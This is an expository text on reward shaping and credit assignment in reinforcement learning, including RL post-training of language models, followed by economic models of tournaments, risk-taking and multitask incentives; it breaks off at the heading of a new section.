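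Suppose two actions lead to final results worth 0.9 and 0.7 on average. If their step-score totals are 50 and 40, the agent still chooses the better action, even though the totals are far from the final values. If the totals are 40 and 50, it chooses the worse action, and if both are 50, it may choose either. Wu and colleagues also give a margin for error. If every inferior action is at least 0.2 worse than the best in its final result, step-score totals that are always within 0.1 of the true values can't make the agent choose an inferior action.

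The condition applies to totals, so a useful step can score low as long as later scores make up for it. Scores based only on immediate progress often fail this condition. For example, an index page may contain no answers itself, but opening it can show the agent which page to read next.

Wu and colleagues tested this with a task in which an agent identifies a hidden target. The agent can call tools that give uncertain evidence, but each call reduces the reward for a correct answer. The task is small enough for them to calculate the best policy exactly. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, under several rewards and compared their behaviour with four known decision rules.

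Models rewarded for the final result behaved most like the best policy, while those rewarded for the immediate progress from each call behaved most like a rule that plans only one call ahead. When the step rewards were potential-based, with small disturbances that cancelled out in the total, the models stayed close to the best policy. The contrast between final and immediate step rewards also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small pretrained language model that received the task in words.

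Another experiment varied how much of the later progress counted towards the current call, from none to all of it. The models switched from the short-sighted rule to the best policy when the weight on later progress was between 0.5 and 0.7. Violations of the condition disappeared from the test cases between 0.90 and 0.95, and the models' behaviour hardly changed above that. This is good evidence that the ranking of actions drove the difference, because the task stayed the same and their behaviour changed with the ranking.

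The condition is less useful as a design rule because a developer can check it only by knowing which actions lead to the best final result, and on a difficult task the agent is supposed to find that out. Potential-based shaping doesn't require this knowledge. The researchers also wrote the step scores in their experiments by hand, whereas developers of language models usually rely on learned scores, which a model may exploit.

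### Guidance that changes or fades

The proof assumes a fixed potential, but the guarantee can still hold if a designer changes the potential during training. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule by Devlin and Kudenko that uses each state's potential as it stood when the agent arrived there. The bonus for a move at time t is γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s). Each value still enters the sum once as a gain and once as a loss, so the terms cancel as before.

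A potential learned from advice during training can change the best policy, even if it starts at zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues had claimed that it would not. They wanted people to be able to give advice in any form, such as a point for each move right or down in a grid whose goal is at the bottom right, and their program learned a potential from the advice while it learned the task. Behboudian and colleagues, who include Harutyunyan, show that the claim fails because the learned potential scores actions as well as states. The current potential of the action the agent has just chosen therefore remains after the cancellation, and this amount differs between actions and stops being zero once learning has begun. A correction removes the bias, but in their experiments the corrected method no longer sped up learning when the advice was good.

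One proposal is to leave the reward alone and add advice to the agent's choice of action, with a weight that falls to zero during training. In the reported experiments, agents with misleading advice still reached the best policy, and agents with good advice learned faster.

Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, present a similar problem because the agent may pursue novelty at the expense of the task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such bonuses into a potential-based form. In two small grid tasks, the conversion stopped the agent from settling on an inferior policy and sometimes sped up training.

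In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) compares twelve families of methods that change the reward during training. Bahrpeyma treats the safety of fixed potentials as established, but finds no settled account of how fast guidance can change before it destabilizes learning.

### What happens before the agent has learned

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how quickly an agent finds it. Many algorithms keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which estimates the return the agent can expect after taking that action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s). The two learners behave identically under a broad class of action-selection methods. The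 potential is therefore an initial guess about which states are good, and experience gradually corrects it. A poor guess can lead the agent to explore the wrong places for a long time, and if the developer stops training early, the agent may keep a policy that reflects the guess more than the task.

The best potential would be the true value of each state, meaning the highest expected return from there. Every best action would then have an average shaped reward of zero, and every other action would have a negative one, so the agent would need to look only one step ahead. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential has to be an estimate.

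Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues set the potential in two versions of a grid task. In the first, each move gives a reward of -1 and goes as intended 80% of the time. The potential is minus the estimated number of moves left, which is the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In the second, the agent has to collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the task. If the estimate is 40 moves, each flag earns a bonus of 8. The agent can't collect a flag twice, so it can't gain extra bonuses by going in a loop.

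Even using the true values as the potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko did this in a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the starting Q-values. When all the Q-values started at zero, the agent quickly found a good route. When they all started at −1, or all at +1, training had not converged after 100,000 steps. If the Q-values start too high, every untried action looks better than the best one found so far, so the agent has to try them all. If they start too low, the first action tried looks better than the rest, and the agent tends to repeat it even if it is bad. Müller and Kudenko calculate that the ideal starting value is slightly below zero.

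Discounting can also make the bonus negative for a step that makes progress. With γ = 0.99, a move from a state with potential 150 to one with potential 151 earns 0.99 × 151 − 150 = −0.51. Later bonuses cancel out this penalty over the episode, but an agent early in training that judges actions by their immediate rewards may avoid the move.

Müller and Kudenko's solution is to shift the potentials by a constant chosen to offset the starting Q-values and the task's usual reward. The potential must stay at zero in states where episodes end, so adding 10 to every other potential takes only 0.1 off the reward for each ordinary step but 10 off the reward for the step into any ending, including the goal. The best policy stays the same, but an inexperienced agent may learn to avoid finishing. A shift in the other direction may make it rush towards whichever ending it finds first.

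## How much harder it is to learn from the final result alone

An agent needs less guidance, such as potential-based shaping, if it reaches a good result by chance and can then work out which of its steps produced it.

### A lock with 20 choices

Suppose a lock opens only after 20 correct choices in a row, each between left and right. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so an agent that chooses at random opens the lock about once in a million attempts. If only opening the lock earns a reward, an attempt with 19 correct choices earns zero, the same as an attempt with none. Now suppose each correct choice earns a reward and the attempt ends at the first mistake. Each failure then reveals the correct choice at that step, so the agent needs at most 21 attempts.

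*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses a chain of this kind to show why exploration matters. In this version, a good action moves the agent one place along the chain, a bad action ends the episode, and the only reward is at the far end. If an agent usually repeats its best-known action and occasionally tries a random one, the number of episodes it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

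An agent can solve the chain with only the final reward if it can see how far along it is. It returns to the furthest place it has reached and tries something new there, which also takes at most 21 attempts. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tests an algorithm that explores strategically on a much harder lock, with 10 actions, 100 steps and complex observations instead of a simple position number. Random play opens that lock with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

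### Which step earned the result

Once an agent has some results to learn from, it has to work out which steps earned them, a problem called *credit assignment*. Suppose the lock always accepts all 20 choices and then shows how many were correct. The agent scores 13, changes only its first choice, and scores 14, so the new first choice must be correct. By testing the other choices in the same way, it can open the lock within 21 attempts. The total provides enough information, but the agent has to compare attempts to work out which choices were correct.

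Chance variation in the rewards increases the number of attempts needed to compare choices. If the reward for each choice varies independently around its average, an itemised report shows each reward with only its own variation, while the total includes the variation of all 20. The total's variance is 20 times larger, so the agent needs about 20 times as many attempts to measure the effect of one choice equally well. That increase is substantial, but the agent still needs far fewer attempts than it would to find one sequence in a million.

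### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia and colleagues prove that learning from totals is affordable in a much wider range of tasks. They mainly study *offline* learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed record of past episodes, and assume that the record gives each episode's total reward but not its step rewards. From a set of candidate reward functions, their method picks the one that minimises the sum, over all recorded episodes, of

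(predicted step rewards added together − recorded total)²

For example, suppose a trip has two legs, first A or B and then C or D. The recorded totals are 5 for A then C, 3 for A then D, and 6 for B then C. D must be worth 2 less than C, and B must be worth 1 more than A, so B then D should total 4, although nobody has tried it. But we can't tell from the record whether A is worth 2 and C is worth 3, or A is worth 1 and C is worth 4, because the total for every trip is the same either way.

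The method works only if the record has enough *coverage* of the relevant states and actions. For each action in each state at each step, coverage is measured by the ratio of how often the policy of interest takes it to how often it appears in the record. The largest of these ratios is the coverage coefficient C, so a small C means good coverage. In a record of random play on the lock, each correct choice appears half the time, while the perfect policy always makes it, so C is 2. The ratio for complete sequences would be 1,048,576.

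Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals might depend on the ratio for complete sequences. Jia and colleagues prove that C is enough. With n recorded episodes of H steps, and totals between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated average return is at most a constant times

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes. Doubling the length of the episodes takes at most eight times as many, whereas doubling the length of the original lock from 20 choices to 40 makes random success a million times rarer.

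The difficult part of the proof is handling errors that cancel. The estimated rewards could be too high in the first half of an episode and too low in the second, yet still add up to the right total. But when many episodes pass through the same state, different first halves are combined with different second halves. If the first-half error varied between routes into that state, some combinations would have the wrong total and the fit would be poor. So the error must be nearly the same for every common route, which keeps the estimate accurate when a new policy combines familiar parts in a new way.

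Any offline learning algorithm can then use the estimated step rewards as if they were recorded ones. This simple approach needs data that covers every policy the algorithm might choose. A more cautious version judges each policy by the least favourable explanation that fits the data, and needs the data to cover only the best policy.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more precisely how much extra data is needed. When each step can earn up to 1, their algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows as H⁴, compared with H⁵ for the cautious version of Jia and colleagues' method. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on H⁴, apart from logarithmic factors, and calculate that losing the per-step rewards multiplies the number of episodes needed by H. Their hardest case has only two actions and no randomness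 in the transitions between states, so the extra episodes are needed because the rewards are added together.

These guarantees hold only if the final result is a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie also consider tasks that give a reward only if every step succeeds, and prove that an offline learner may need on the order of 2ᴴ episodes even when C is small. For the original lock, which is such a task, a record of random play includes every individual choice many times but is likely to contain only failures unless it has about a million attempts.

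The lock's reward can be rewritten as a sum of per-step rewards if each state records whether the agent has made a mistake so far and the reward is attached to the last step. The difficulty then moves into the coverage coefficient C, which rises from 2 to about a million because random play almost never reaches the last step without a mistake.

### Turning final results into step scores

Developers can create step scores without asking anyone to judge the steps. They start from an intermediate step, let some policy μ finish the task many times, and average the final results. This average estimates the step's Q-value under μ. The step's *advantage* measures how much it improved the agent's prospects, and equals its Q-value minus the average result μ would get from the state before the step.

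Jia and colleagues prove that using the advantages of any policy μ as step rewards preserves the best policy, but that using its Q-values may not. We can picture their counterexample as two rooms. The agent enters one room, receiving no reward for doing so, and then opens one of two doors. The doors give rewards of 1 and 0 in the left room, and 2/3 and 1/2 in the right room. μ enters the left room, and would open the worse door in either room.

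| Route | True return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room, better door | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left room, worse door | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right room, better door | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| Right room, worse door | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With Q-values as rewards, the agent earns 0.5 for entering the right room, because μ would go on to collect 0.5 there. It then earns the value of the door as well, so the right room appears better and the agent loses a third of the achievable return. Advantages avoid this double counting. They equal the task reward plus a potential-based bonus, where each state's potential is its value under μ, so on average they add up to the true return minus the return of μ.

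Advantages may still be hard to estimate. If μ plays the lock at random, a correct first choice raises its chance of success from about one in a million to two in a million, and detecting that difference would take millions of trials. The method is more practical when μ already succeeds fairly often.

### A task that is easy only with step rewards

In *online* learning, the agent has to gather its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this setting that learns from each episode's total reward. The number of episodes it needs grows in proportion to H³ and to the environment's *coverability*, the coverage coefficient that the best possible record would have for all the policies under consideration. This is only about H times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

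An algorithm that only fits step rewards to the observed totals and then acts on them can miss the best action. Suppose two actions really lead to totals of 0.40 and 0.39, and the agent has tried only the one that gives 0.39. Estimated step rewards that put the other action's total at 0.38 fit the data perfectly, so an agent that accepts them never discovers the better action. Chen and colleagues' algorithm instead favours estimates that predict a high return while still fitting the data, which leads the agent to test them.

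The same paper also constructs tasks in which the gap between totals and step rewards is exponential. Each task has two steps and a secret direction in a space of d dimensions. The agent chooses a direction from a long list. If x measures how closely its choice matches the secret direction, the average rewards are

first step: (1 + x + bonus)/3

second step: (1 − x)/3

The bonus is above zero only for the exact match. When the agent sees both rewards, it can use x to tell whether it is getting closer, and it can come within ε of the best return in about d²/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. When it sees only the total, x cancels out. Every wrong direction then has an average total of 2/3 and the right one slightly more, so the agent has to search the list without knowing whether it is getting closer. Chen and colleagues prove that to come within 0.1 of the best return at least three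 times in four, any algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d. With 100 dimensions, the list in their proof can have about 640 million directions. The agent knows from the start how its actions lead to states, so the difficulty comes only from the missing step rewards.

This is consistent with the offline result, because the number of episodes needed there depends on C. A record that includes all 640 million directions equally often has a C of 640 million for the best policy. For C to be small, the record would have to include the secret direction often, which would take luck or someone who already had a good idea of the answer. With good coverage, losing the step rewards increases the number of episodes needed by a modest factor. Without good coverage, step rewards can let an agent learn about actions it has never tried, while totals may not. The construction relies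 on exact cancellation, which is probably rare in practice, but it rules out any general guarantee that totals are nearly as good as step rewards.

### Changing the density and size of rewards

These theorems describe specially designed algorithms and worst cases. Experiments in small environments show how common training methods respond.

Park, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse to Dense*, tested whether agents learn better if they are first rewarded only for reaching the goal and receive guidance later. The idea came partly from Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats that had explored a maze without food did better than the others once food was introduced. Some agents received potential-based rewards for approaching the goal throughout training, some only during an initial period, some only after it, and some never. The researchers tried switching after roughly 1/12, 1/6 and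 1/4 of training, with at least six runs per setting. The table shows average scores, which are on a different scale for each task.

| Task | Goal reward only | Guidance throughout | Guidance added at 1/12 | Added at 1/6 | Added at 1/4 | Guidance removed (best of three times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | 0 | 64.2 | 65.5 | 65.7 | 94.2 | 0 |
| Moon landing | 142.5 | 139.7 | 138.7 | 63.4 | 168.9 | 142.4 |
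| Pole balancing | 0.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 14.6 | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Playroom maze | 17.5 | 18.9 | 23.0 | 21.9 | 25.8 | 17.6 |

In each of these tasks, the best score came from adding guidance later, but the benefit depended heavily on timing. On the robot arm, two of the three switching times scored barely higher than guidance throughout. In the moon landing, switching at 1/6 of training gave less than half the score of either constant scheme, and results varied greatly between runs. The comparison also favours switching because it sets the best of three switching times against a single constant scheme. Agents whose guidance was removed had it for at most a quarter of training, so their low scores don't show that early guidance is harmful.

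The published algorithm doesn't set the potential to zero at the end of an episode either, so the guidance may have changed the goal slightly by rewarding agents for finishing near the target.

Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, varied the size of the reward in a simulated task where a robot arm slides a puck to a target. The standard reward is −1 for each step before the puck reaches the target and 0 afterwards. Scaling the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged, but the trained robots succeeded in 39% of tests with a penalty of 1, 59% with 2, 69% with 6, 52% with 11 and 46% with 16.

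Changing every step's reward by the same amount had an even larger effect. Subtracting 1 raised the success rate to 73%, and adding 1 lowered it to 0.3%, although neither change affects the best policy in episodes of fixed length. The success rates probably changed because the training method relabels many stored steps as successes and gives them a reward of 0. After the designers added 1 to the other rewards, an ordinary failed step also earned 0, so the robot could no longer distinguish it from a relabelled success.

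The exact percentages are unreliable because Vargas and colleagues trained each robot with only one random seed. The success rate was 59% when an extra penalty of 1 applied to 70% of the steps before success, 40% when it applied to 90% of them, and 59% when it applied to all of them, which suggests a lot of random variation. Five different settings also have identical results to three decimal places, possibly because of a recording error.

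### Starting from a pretrained language model

A pretrained language model doesn't start from random play, so a reward for the final answer can be enough for it to learn. The table applies the lock example to a model that needs 20 correct steps to solve a problem, assuming each step is equally likely to be right and mistakes are independent. The last column is the chance that a GRPO group of eight attempts contains at least one success. Without a success, the model learns nothing from the group.

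| Chance of getting each step right | Whole solution correct | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 131,072 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,253 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 12% | 65% |

A modest improvement in each step therefore gives the model something to learn from much more often, so training can show no progress for a long time and then speed up.

The offline guarantee is less reassuring here than for the lock that displays a total. Jia and colleagues point out that when each action adds a piece of text and the state is all the text so far, the last state contains the whole solution, so covering individual steps means covering complete solutions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that if an algorithm can only sample complete answers from a model and have them scored, the number of scored answers must, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the coverage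 coefficient for complete sequences. With far fewer, probably none of the sampled answers will be successful.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified language model. Final-answer rewards efficiently raise the probability of good answers that the model already gives fairly often. Learning answers beyond these can take a number of scored attempts that grows exponentially with answer length. Step rewards can reduce that number, but the analysis assumes they are accurate.

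Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, saw the same pattern when they rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with a success rate of about 3.5% made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned the quotation, while a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. They also found that accurate partial credit can teach a model to do something it almost never does at first, but they could give that credit because they already knew the answer.

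## What the economics of contests predicts

An agent in training usually earns its final reward for its own result, regardless of how others do. Employers, by contrast, often reward people for beating someone else, as when one salesperson wins the bonus or one vice-president becomes president. Economists call this kind of contest a *tournament*, and their models predict how hard the contestants will work and how much risk they will take. A related model predicts what happens to work that earns no reward.

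### How a prize creates effort

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, describe two workers whose output is effort plus luck. Effort in their paper means investment in skills over a career, but the reasoning also applies to work over a single month. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other W₂, however close the result.

Extra effort pays off only when it changes who wins. Its value is therefore the prize gap times the increase in the chance of winning, and each worker adds effort until the next unit costs more than that. Two equally able workers choose the same effort, so luck decides the winner, and a little more effort would matter only in a near tie. If g(0) is the probability density of a tie, the workers stop adding effort when

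cost of one more unit of effort = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the difference in their luck has a standard deviation of σ√2, and g(0) is 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.28/σ. Doubling σ therefore halves the incentive to work.

Suppose two traders at a bank compete for a $1,000 bonus, and the loser gets nothing. A trader who does more research makes a higher average profit, but each extra $1,000 of profit takes more effort than the last. Making an average profit of x thousand dollars takes effort worth x²/2 dollars to the trader.

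| Spread of each trader's luck ($ thousands) | Extra chance of winning per $1,000 of average profit | Average profit ($ thousands) | Cost of effort | Average bonus minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 points | 28.2 | $398 | $102 |
| 20 | 1.4 points | 14.1 | $99 | $401 |
| 40 | 0.7 points | 7.1 | $25 | $475 |

Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. Giving both traders another $200 would make the contest more attractive to enter, but they would work no harder. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why someone's salary might triple on promotion from vice-president to president, although their skills have not suddenly tripled. The president's salary motivates the people still trying to become president.

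A commission of $28.20 per $1,000 of profit would produce the same effort as the contest in the first row. Lazear and Rosen prove that, for risk-neutral workers, a well-chosen prize gap is as efficient as a well-chosen payment per unit of output. They add that a prize for beating a fixed standard can produce the same effort. Such a prize is closer to a single agent's terminal reward than a contest is.

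### When contestants choose their own luck

Traders can often choose how much risk to take. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) shows that when contestants control both the average and the spread of their output, the only equilibrium has excessive risk and low effort. This contradicts a footnote in which Lazear and Rosen, who assume that workers can't choose their risk, say that the assumption makes no difference if the workers are risk-neutral.

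In this model, the contestants choose their risk, see each other's choice, and then decide how hard to work. Suppose both traders start with a spread of 10 and one switches to 40. The result now depends more on luck, so both work less, and each trader's average profit falls from 28.2 to 9.7. Each still wins half the time, but their average bonus minus the cost of effort rises from $102 to $453. If the other trader also switches to 40, it rises to $475, and the bank pays the same bonus for a quarter of the original profit. Kräkel (2007) compares this to implicit collusion in *Optimal Risk Taking in an Uneven Tournament Game with Risk Averse Players*, because the traders reach it without any agreement.

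The high-risk outcome is stable only if the traders can see each other's risk. Otherwise, when both have a spread of 40, either one can secretly cut theirs to 10, work slightly harder, and raise their average gain from $475 to about $479.

Hvide's remedy is to give the highest prize for the "most moderate" output, which can sustain low risk and high effort. Suppose the bonus goes to the trader whose profit is closer to $30,000. If both average $30,000 with a spread of 10, each wins half the time. A trader who widens their own spread from 10 to 40 wins only 16% of the time, and one who stops working also moves away from the target. But this version requires the bank to know in advance what a good profit would be, and it penalises a trader who honestly does much better.

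### Why the contestant who is behind gambles

A contestant who is behind can improve their chances by taking more risk. Suppose a rival has already finished and the other contestant expects to score 1 point less. If luck gives the trailing contestant's score a spread of 1 point, they win about 16% of the time. If the spread is 3 points, they win about 37% of the time. The leader's chance falls from 84% to 63%, so the leader prefers a smaller spread. Equal contestants each win half the time, whatever the spread.

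Like the delivery robot with a deadline, the trailing contestant may be risk-neutral about the prize and still prefer a wider spread of scores. Believing you are ahead can affect risk-taking in the same way as a real lead. *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025) finds that people who overestimate their ability can take less risk than rational contestants, perhaps because they think they are already ahead.

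More luck lowers effort in an even contest but can raise it in a very uneven one. Suppose one contestant is 2 points ahead and the difference in their luck has a spread of 1. A small increase in effort raises the chance of winning at a rate of about 5 percentage points per point scored. With a spread of 2, the rate is about 12 percentage points. The extra luck gives the weaker contestant a reason to try, and the stronger one has to respond.

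Kräkel shows that if contestants can make the result as random as they like, the weaker one always does at least as well by choosing maximum randomness, because a pure lottery gives an even chance for no effort. But when the available risks are limited, the weaker contestant may have a better chance with the lower risk, so the one behind will not necessarily gamble. More risk may also change how hard both contestants work, and may increase the favourite's lead in effort.

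With three or more contestants, a single prize for first place encourages even evenly matched contestants to take risks. Suppose three such traders compete for $900, so each has a one-in-three chance of winning and an expected prize of $300. If one trader takes enormous risks, that trader finishes first almost half the time and last almost half the time, and the trader's expected prize rises to nearly $450. A $900 penalty for finishing last cancels out this gain, because the trader also finishes last more often. The penalty also strengthens the incentive to work, because extra effort makes first place more likely and last place less likely. In this example, effort depends on the prize plus the penalty, and risk-taking depends on the prize minus the penalty.

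*Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks* (Gilpatric, 2009) finds that this combination lets an organiser control effort and risk separately. This is useful because only some organisers want risk. A company running a research contest may care only about the best idea, while an employer who needs every worker's output is harmed by each failure.

### When free choice of luck doesn't destroy effort

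Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about large top prizes. In their model, contestants choose how hard to work and can add any fair gamble to their output, provided the output never falls below zero. One example is the Liverpool and Manchester Railway's 1829 contest to find the best locomotive. One entry was horse-powered and relatively predictable, while another had an untried design that might have proved exceptionally powerful or failed completely.

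Applying their model to the two traders shows why effort survives. In equilibrium, each trader's profit is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twice the average, which we call x thousand dollars. A profit of y thousand dollars then wins with probability y/(2x). Because this probability rises in a straight line with y, a fair gamble within that range leaves the chance of winning unchanged. But more effort helps, since each extra $1,000 of average profit adds 1/(2x) to the chance of winning. With a bonus of $1,000, that extra profit is worth 1,000/(2x) dollars to the trader and costs x dollars in effort, so both traders work until their average profit is about $22,400.

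An earlier version of the paper, by Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2022), explains the difference from Hvide's result. Hvide sets no limit on how low output can fall. With a lower limit L and equal contestants, the condition for effort x becomes

(x − L) × cost of one more unit of effort = total prize money / number of contestants

The next table applies this to the traders, with money other than the bonus in thousands of dollars.

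| Lowest possible profit | Average profit | Range of profits | Average bonus minus cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 0.5 | −1,000 to 1,001 | $500 |
| −100 | 4.8 | −100 to 110 | $489 |
| 0 | 22.4 | 0 to 45 | $250 |
| 10 | 27.9 | 10 to 46 | $110 |
| 15.8 | 31.6 | 15.8 to 47 | $0 |

A trader who can't lose money needs a good average profit to have a good chance of a high one. With an average of 10, for example, the trader can make 40 or more at most a quarter of the time. If large losses are possible, a trader with an average near zero can make a high profit half the time and an equally large loss the other half. The loser of the contest gets nothing however large the loss, so a huge loss is no worse for the trader than a small one.

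The two models also differ in timing, because contestants in *Choosing Your Own Luck* choose effort and risk together. But timing can't be the main reason for the different results, since effort also falls to zero in this model as the limit on losses disappears.

The limit has to restrict the gamble itself. If the bank only withholds bonuses for profits below a minimum, traders can still take gambles that may leave them below it. Kim and colleagues show that raising such a minimum lowers effort, because a trader can take a gamble that yields either zero or the minimum.

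Allowing gambles can even increase effort compared with a contest in which the hardest worker always wins. In that contest, each trader has to keep their effort unpredictable, because a rival who knew it could win by working slightly harder. Varying effort is wasteful when each extra unit is harder to supply than the last. Allowing gambles lowers average profit from about 29.8 to 22.4 with two traders, but raises it from about 4.3 to 7.1 when 20 traders compete for the same bonus.

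### How the split of the prizes affects effort and risk

The 2022 version finds that effort doesn't depend on how the organiser divides the prize money, while the 2025 version finds that giving it all to the winner maximises effort. These results are compatible because, when each unit of effort is harder than the last, the split makes no difference, so giving everything to the winner does as well as any other scheme.

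The reason is that gambling makes the expected prize proportional to output. Suppose three traders share $1,000 of prize money. Each receives a third of it on average, so however the bank divides the money, an extra $1,000 of profit is worth 333/x dollars, where x is the average profit in thousands of dollars. Each trader therefore averages $18,300. A larger top prize only makes profits more variable. They range from 0 to about $55,000 if the winner takes everything, and from 0 to about $27,000 if the top two receive $500 each.

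When each unit of effort costs less than the last, contestants would rather vary their effort than add luck. A larger top prize encourages them to vary it more, which lets them exert more effort on average for the same average cost. Kim and colleagues also prove that winner-take-all prizes maximise effort when the marginal cost rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They have no proof for cases where the marginal cost changes direction more than once.

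Their model assumes that taking or avoiding risk is free. With rising effort costs, adding even a small cost for either means that different prize schemes no longer produce equal effort. If taking risks is costly, winner-take-all prizes produce the least effort, because they encourage the most risk. If preventing variation is costly, as it may be on a production line, winner-take-all prizes produce the most effort.

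The models agree much more about risk than about effort. Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024) describe pervasive risk-taking as a robust prediction of the theory that followed Hvide's paper, and researchers have tested this prediction in laboratories and with records from sport and finance.

### Work that nobody measures

The contest models treat output as a single number, but most jobs have several parts. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder and critics expect them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking, but they can both be right.

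Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary spends 20 hours a week on tested skills and 20 on discussion. Time spent on one makes the other more tiring. If the school pays a bonus for each hour of tested teaching, then for every dollar of that bonus the teacher adds one hour of tested teaching and gives up half an hour of discussion. An hour of tested teaching is worth $8 to the school. The last two columns show the value of the change in teaching, minus the cost of the teacher's extra effort, for two possible values of an hour of discussion.

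| Bonus per tested hour | Tested hours | Discussion hours | Net gain if discussion is worth $4 an hour | Net gain if discussion is worth $16 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $0 | $0 |
| $4 | 24 | 18 | $16 | −$8 |
| $6 | 26 | 17 | $18 | −$18 |
| $8 | 28 | 16 | $16 | −$32 |

The best bonus is $8 minus half the value of an hour of discussion. It is $6 in the first case and zero in the second, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. A school that ignored discussion would set the bonus at $8, see the tested hours rise by 40%, and might not notice the loss of discussion time.

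The result depends on the tasks competing with each other. If good discussions made the tested skills easier to teach, a bonus for those skills would also encourage good discussions, which the school can't measure. The best bonus would then be higher than $8.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for tasks that take up the same time. Suppose a builder can spend time on finishing on schedule or on working carefully, and the house is worthless without some care. Any bonus for finishing on time makes an hour spent on speed more rewarding than an hour spent on care, so the builder stops taking care. With a fixed payment, the builder is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks, so the fixed payment is better even if the builder is risk-neutral.

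They suggest this is one reason home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, while commercial building contracts often do. Commercial work is more standardised, so the customer can check its quality more easily. They acknowledge that the difference could also arise because homeowners often change the design during the work, which would cancel any agreed deadline.

An employer can change the job instead of the pay. One worker could do the easily measured tasks under strong incentives, while another does the rest for a fixed salary. The employer can also restrict activities that compete with the unmeasured work.

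### What changes for a single trained agent

A fixed target can make a single trained agent gamble, even though it may have no rival with whom to reduce effort. Suppose a trader earns $1,000 for reaching a profit target, can't make a loss, and can take any fair gamble. If the target is $28,000, the best plan is to reach it every time, which costs $392 of effort and leaves $608. If the target is $40,000, reaching it every time leaves only $200. The trader does better by working enough to average $25,000 in profit and gambling to reach the target, which succeeds 62.5% of the time and leaves about $312 on average.

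If the trader lost nothing by working harder and could average $40,000, there would be no reason to gamble. An agent that earns only a terminal reward may be in this position, because it loses nothing by taking an extra step unless the designer discounts rewards or limits the length of the episode. A per-step penalty gives the agent a reason to take fewer steps, which can make a gamble worthwhile. An agent that loses nothing by taking extra steps may still gamble if it can't reach the target reliably.

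A designer can remove the incentive to gamble by making the final reward proportional to the result, so that the next unit earns the same whether a worker is ahead or behind. With a target, a worker who has already reached it has no reason to continue, and one who is far behind has reason to take a large risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom recount an earlier proof that a proportional final reward, with no separate reward for intermediate results, can be the efficient scheme when a worker can watch the total grow and adjust their effort. The proof assumes a particular kind of steady random variation and a worker whose attitude to risk doesn't change with wealth, so it doesn't show that designers should always leave out per-step rewards.

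The prize levels in Lazear and Rosen's model matter because a worker can refuse to take part. A trained agent usually has no such outside option, so adding the same amount to every possible return doesn't change its best policy, as in the grid with two exits. For a self-driving car, staying parked works like an outside option, so adding the same amount to the return from every trip, but not from staying parked, can make the car set out.

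Fixed pay works in the multitask model because people willingly do some work without a bonus. For an agent that learns only from rewards, a constant reward gives no reason to prefer one action to another. A pretrained language model may start with useful habits, but a constant reward doesn't reinforce them. The designer therefore can't solve the problem of unmeasured work by switching to a constant reward.

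Whether an agent neglects work that earns no reward of its own depends on what the final reward covers. A robot that has to check a gate before it can deliver a parcel will learn to check it, even without a reward for checking. If the check protects other people but makes no difference to the delivery, the robot has no reason to do it. A penalty per step, a time limit or a bonus for speed would give it a reason to skip the check.

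## How people respond to prizes and to pay along the way

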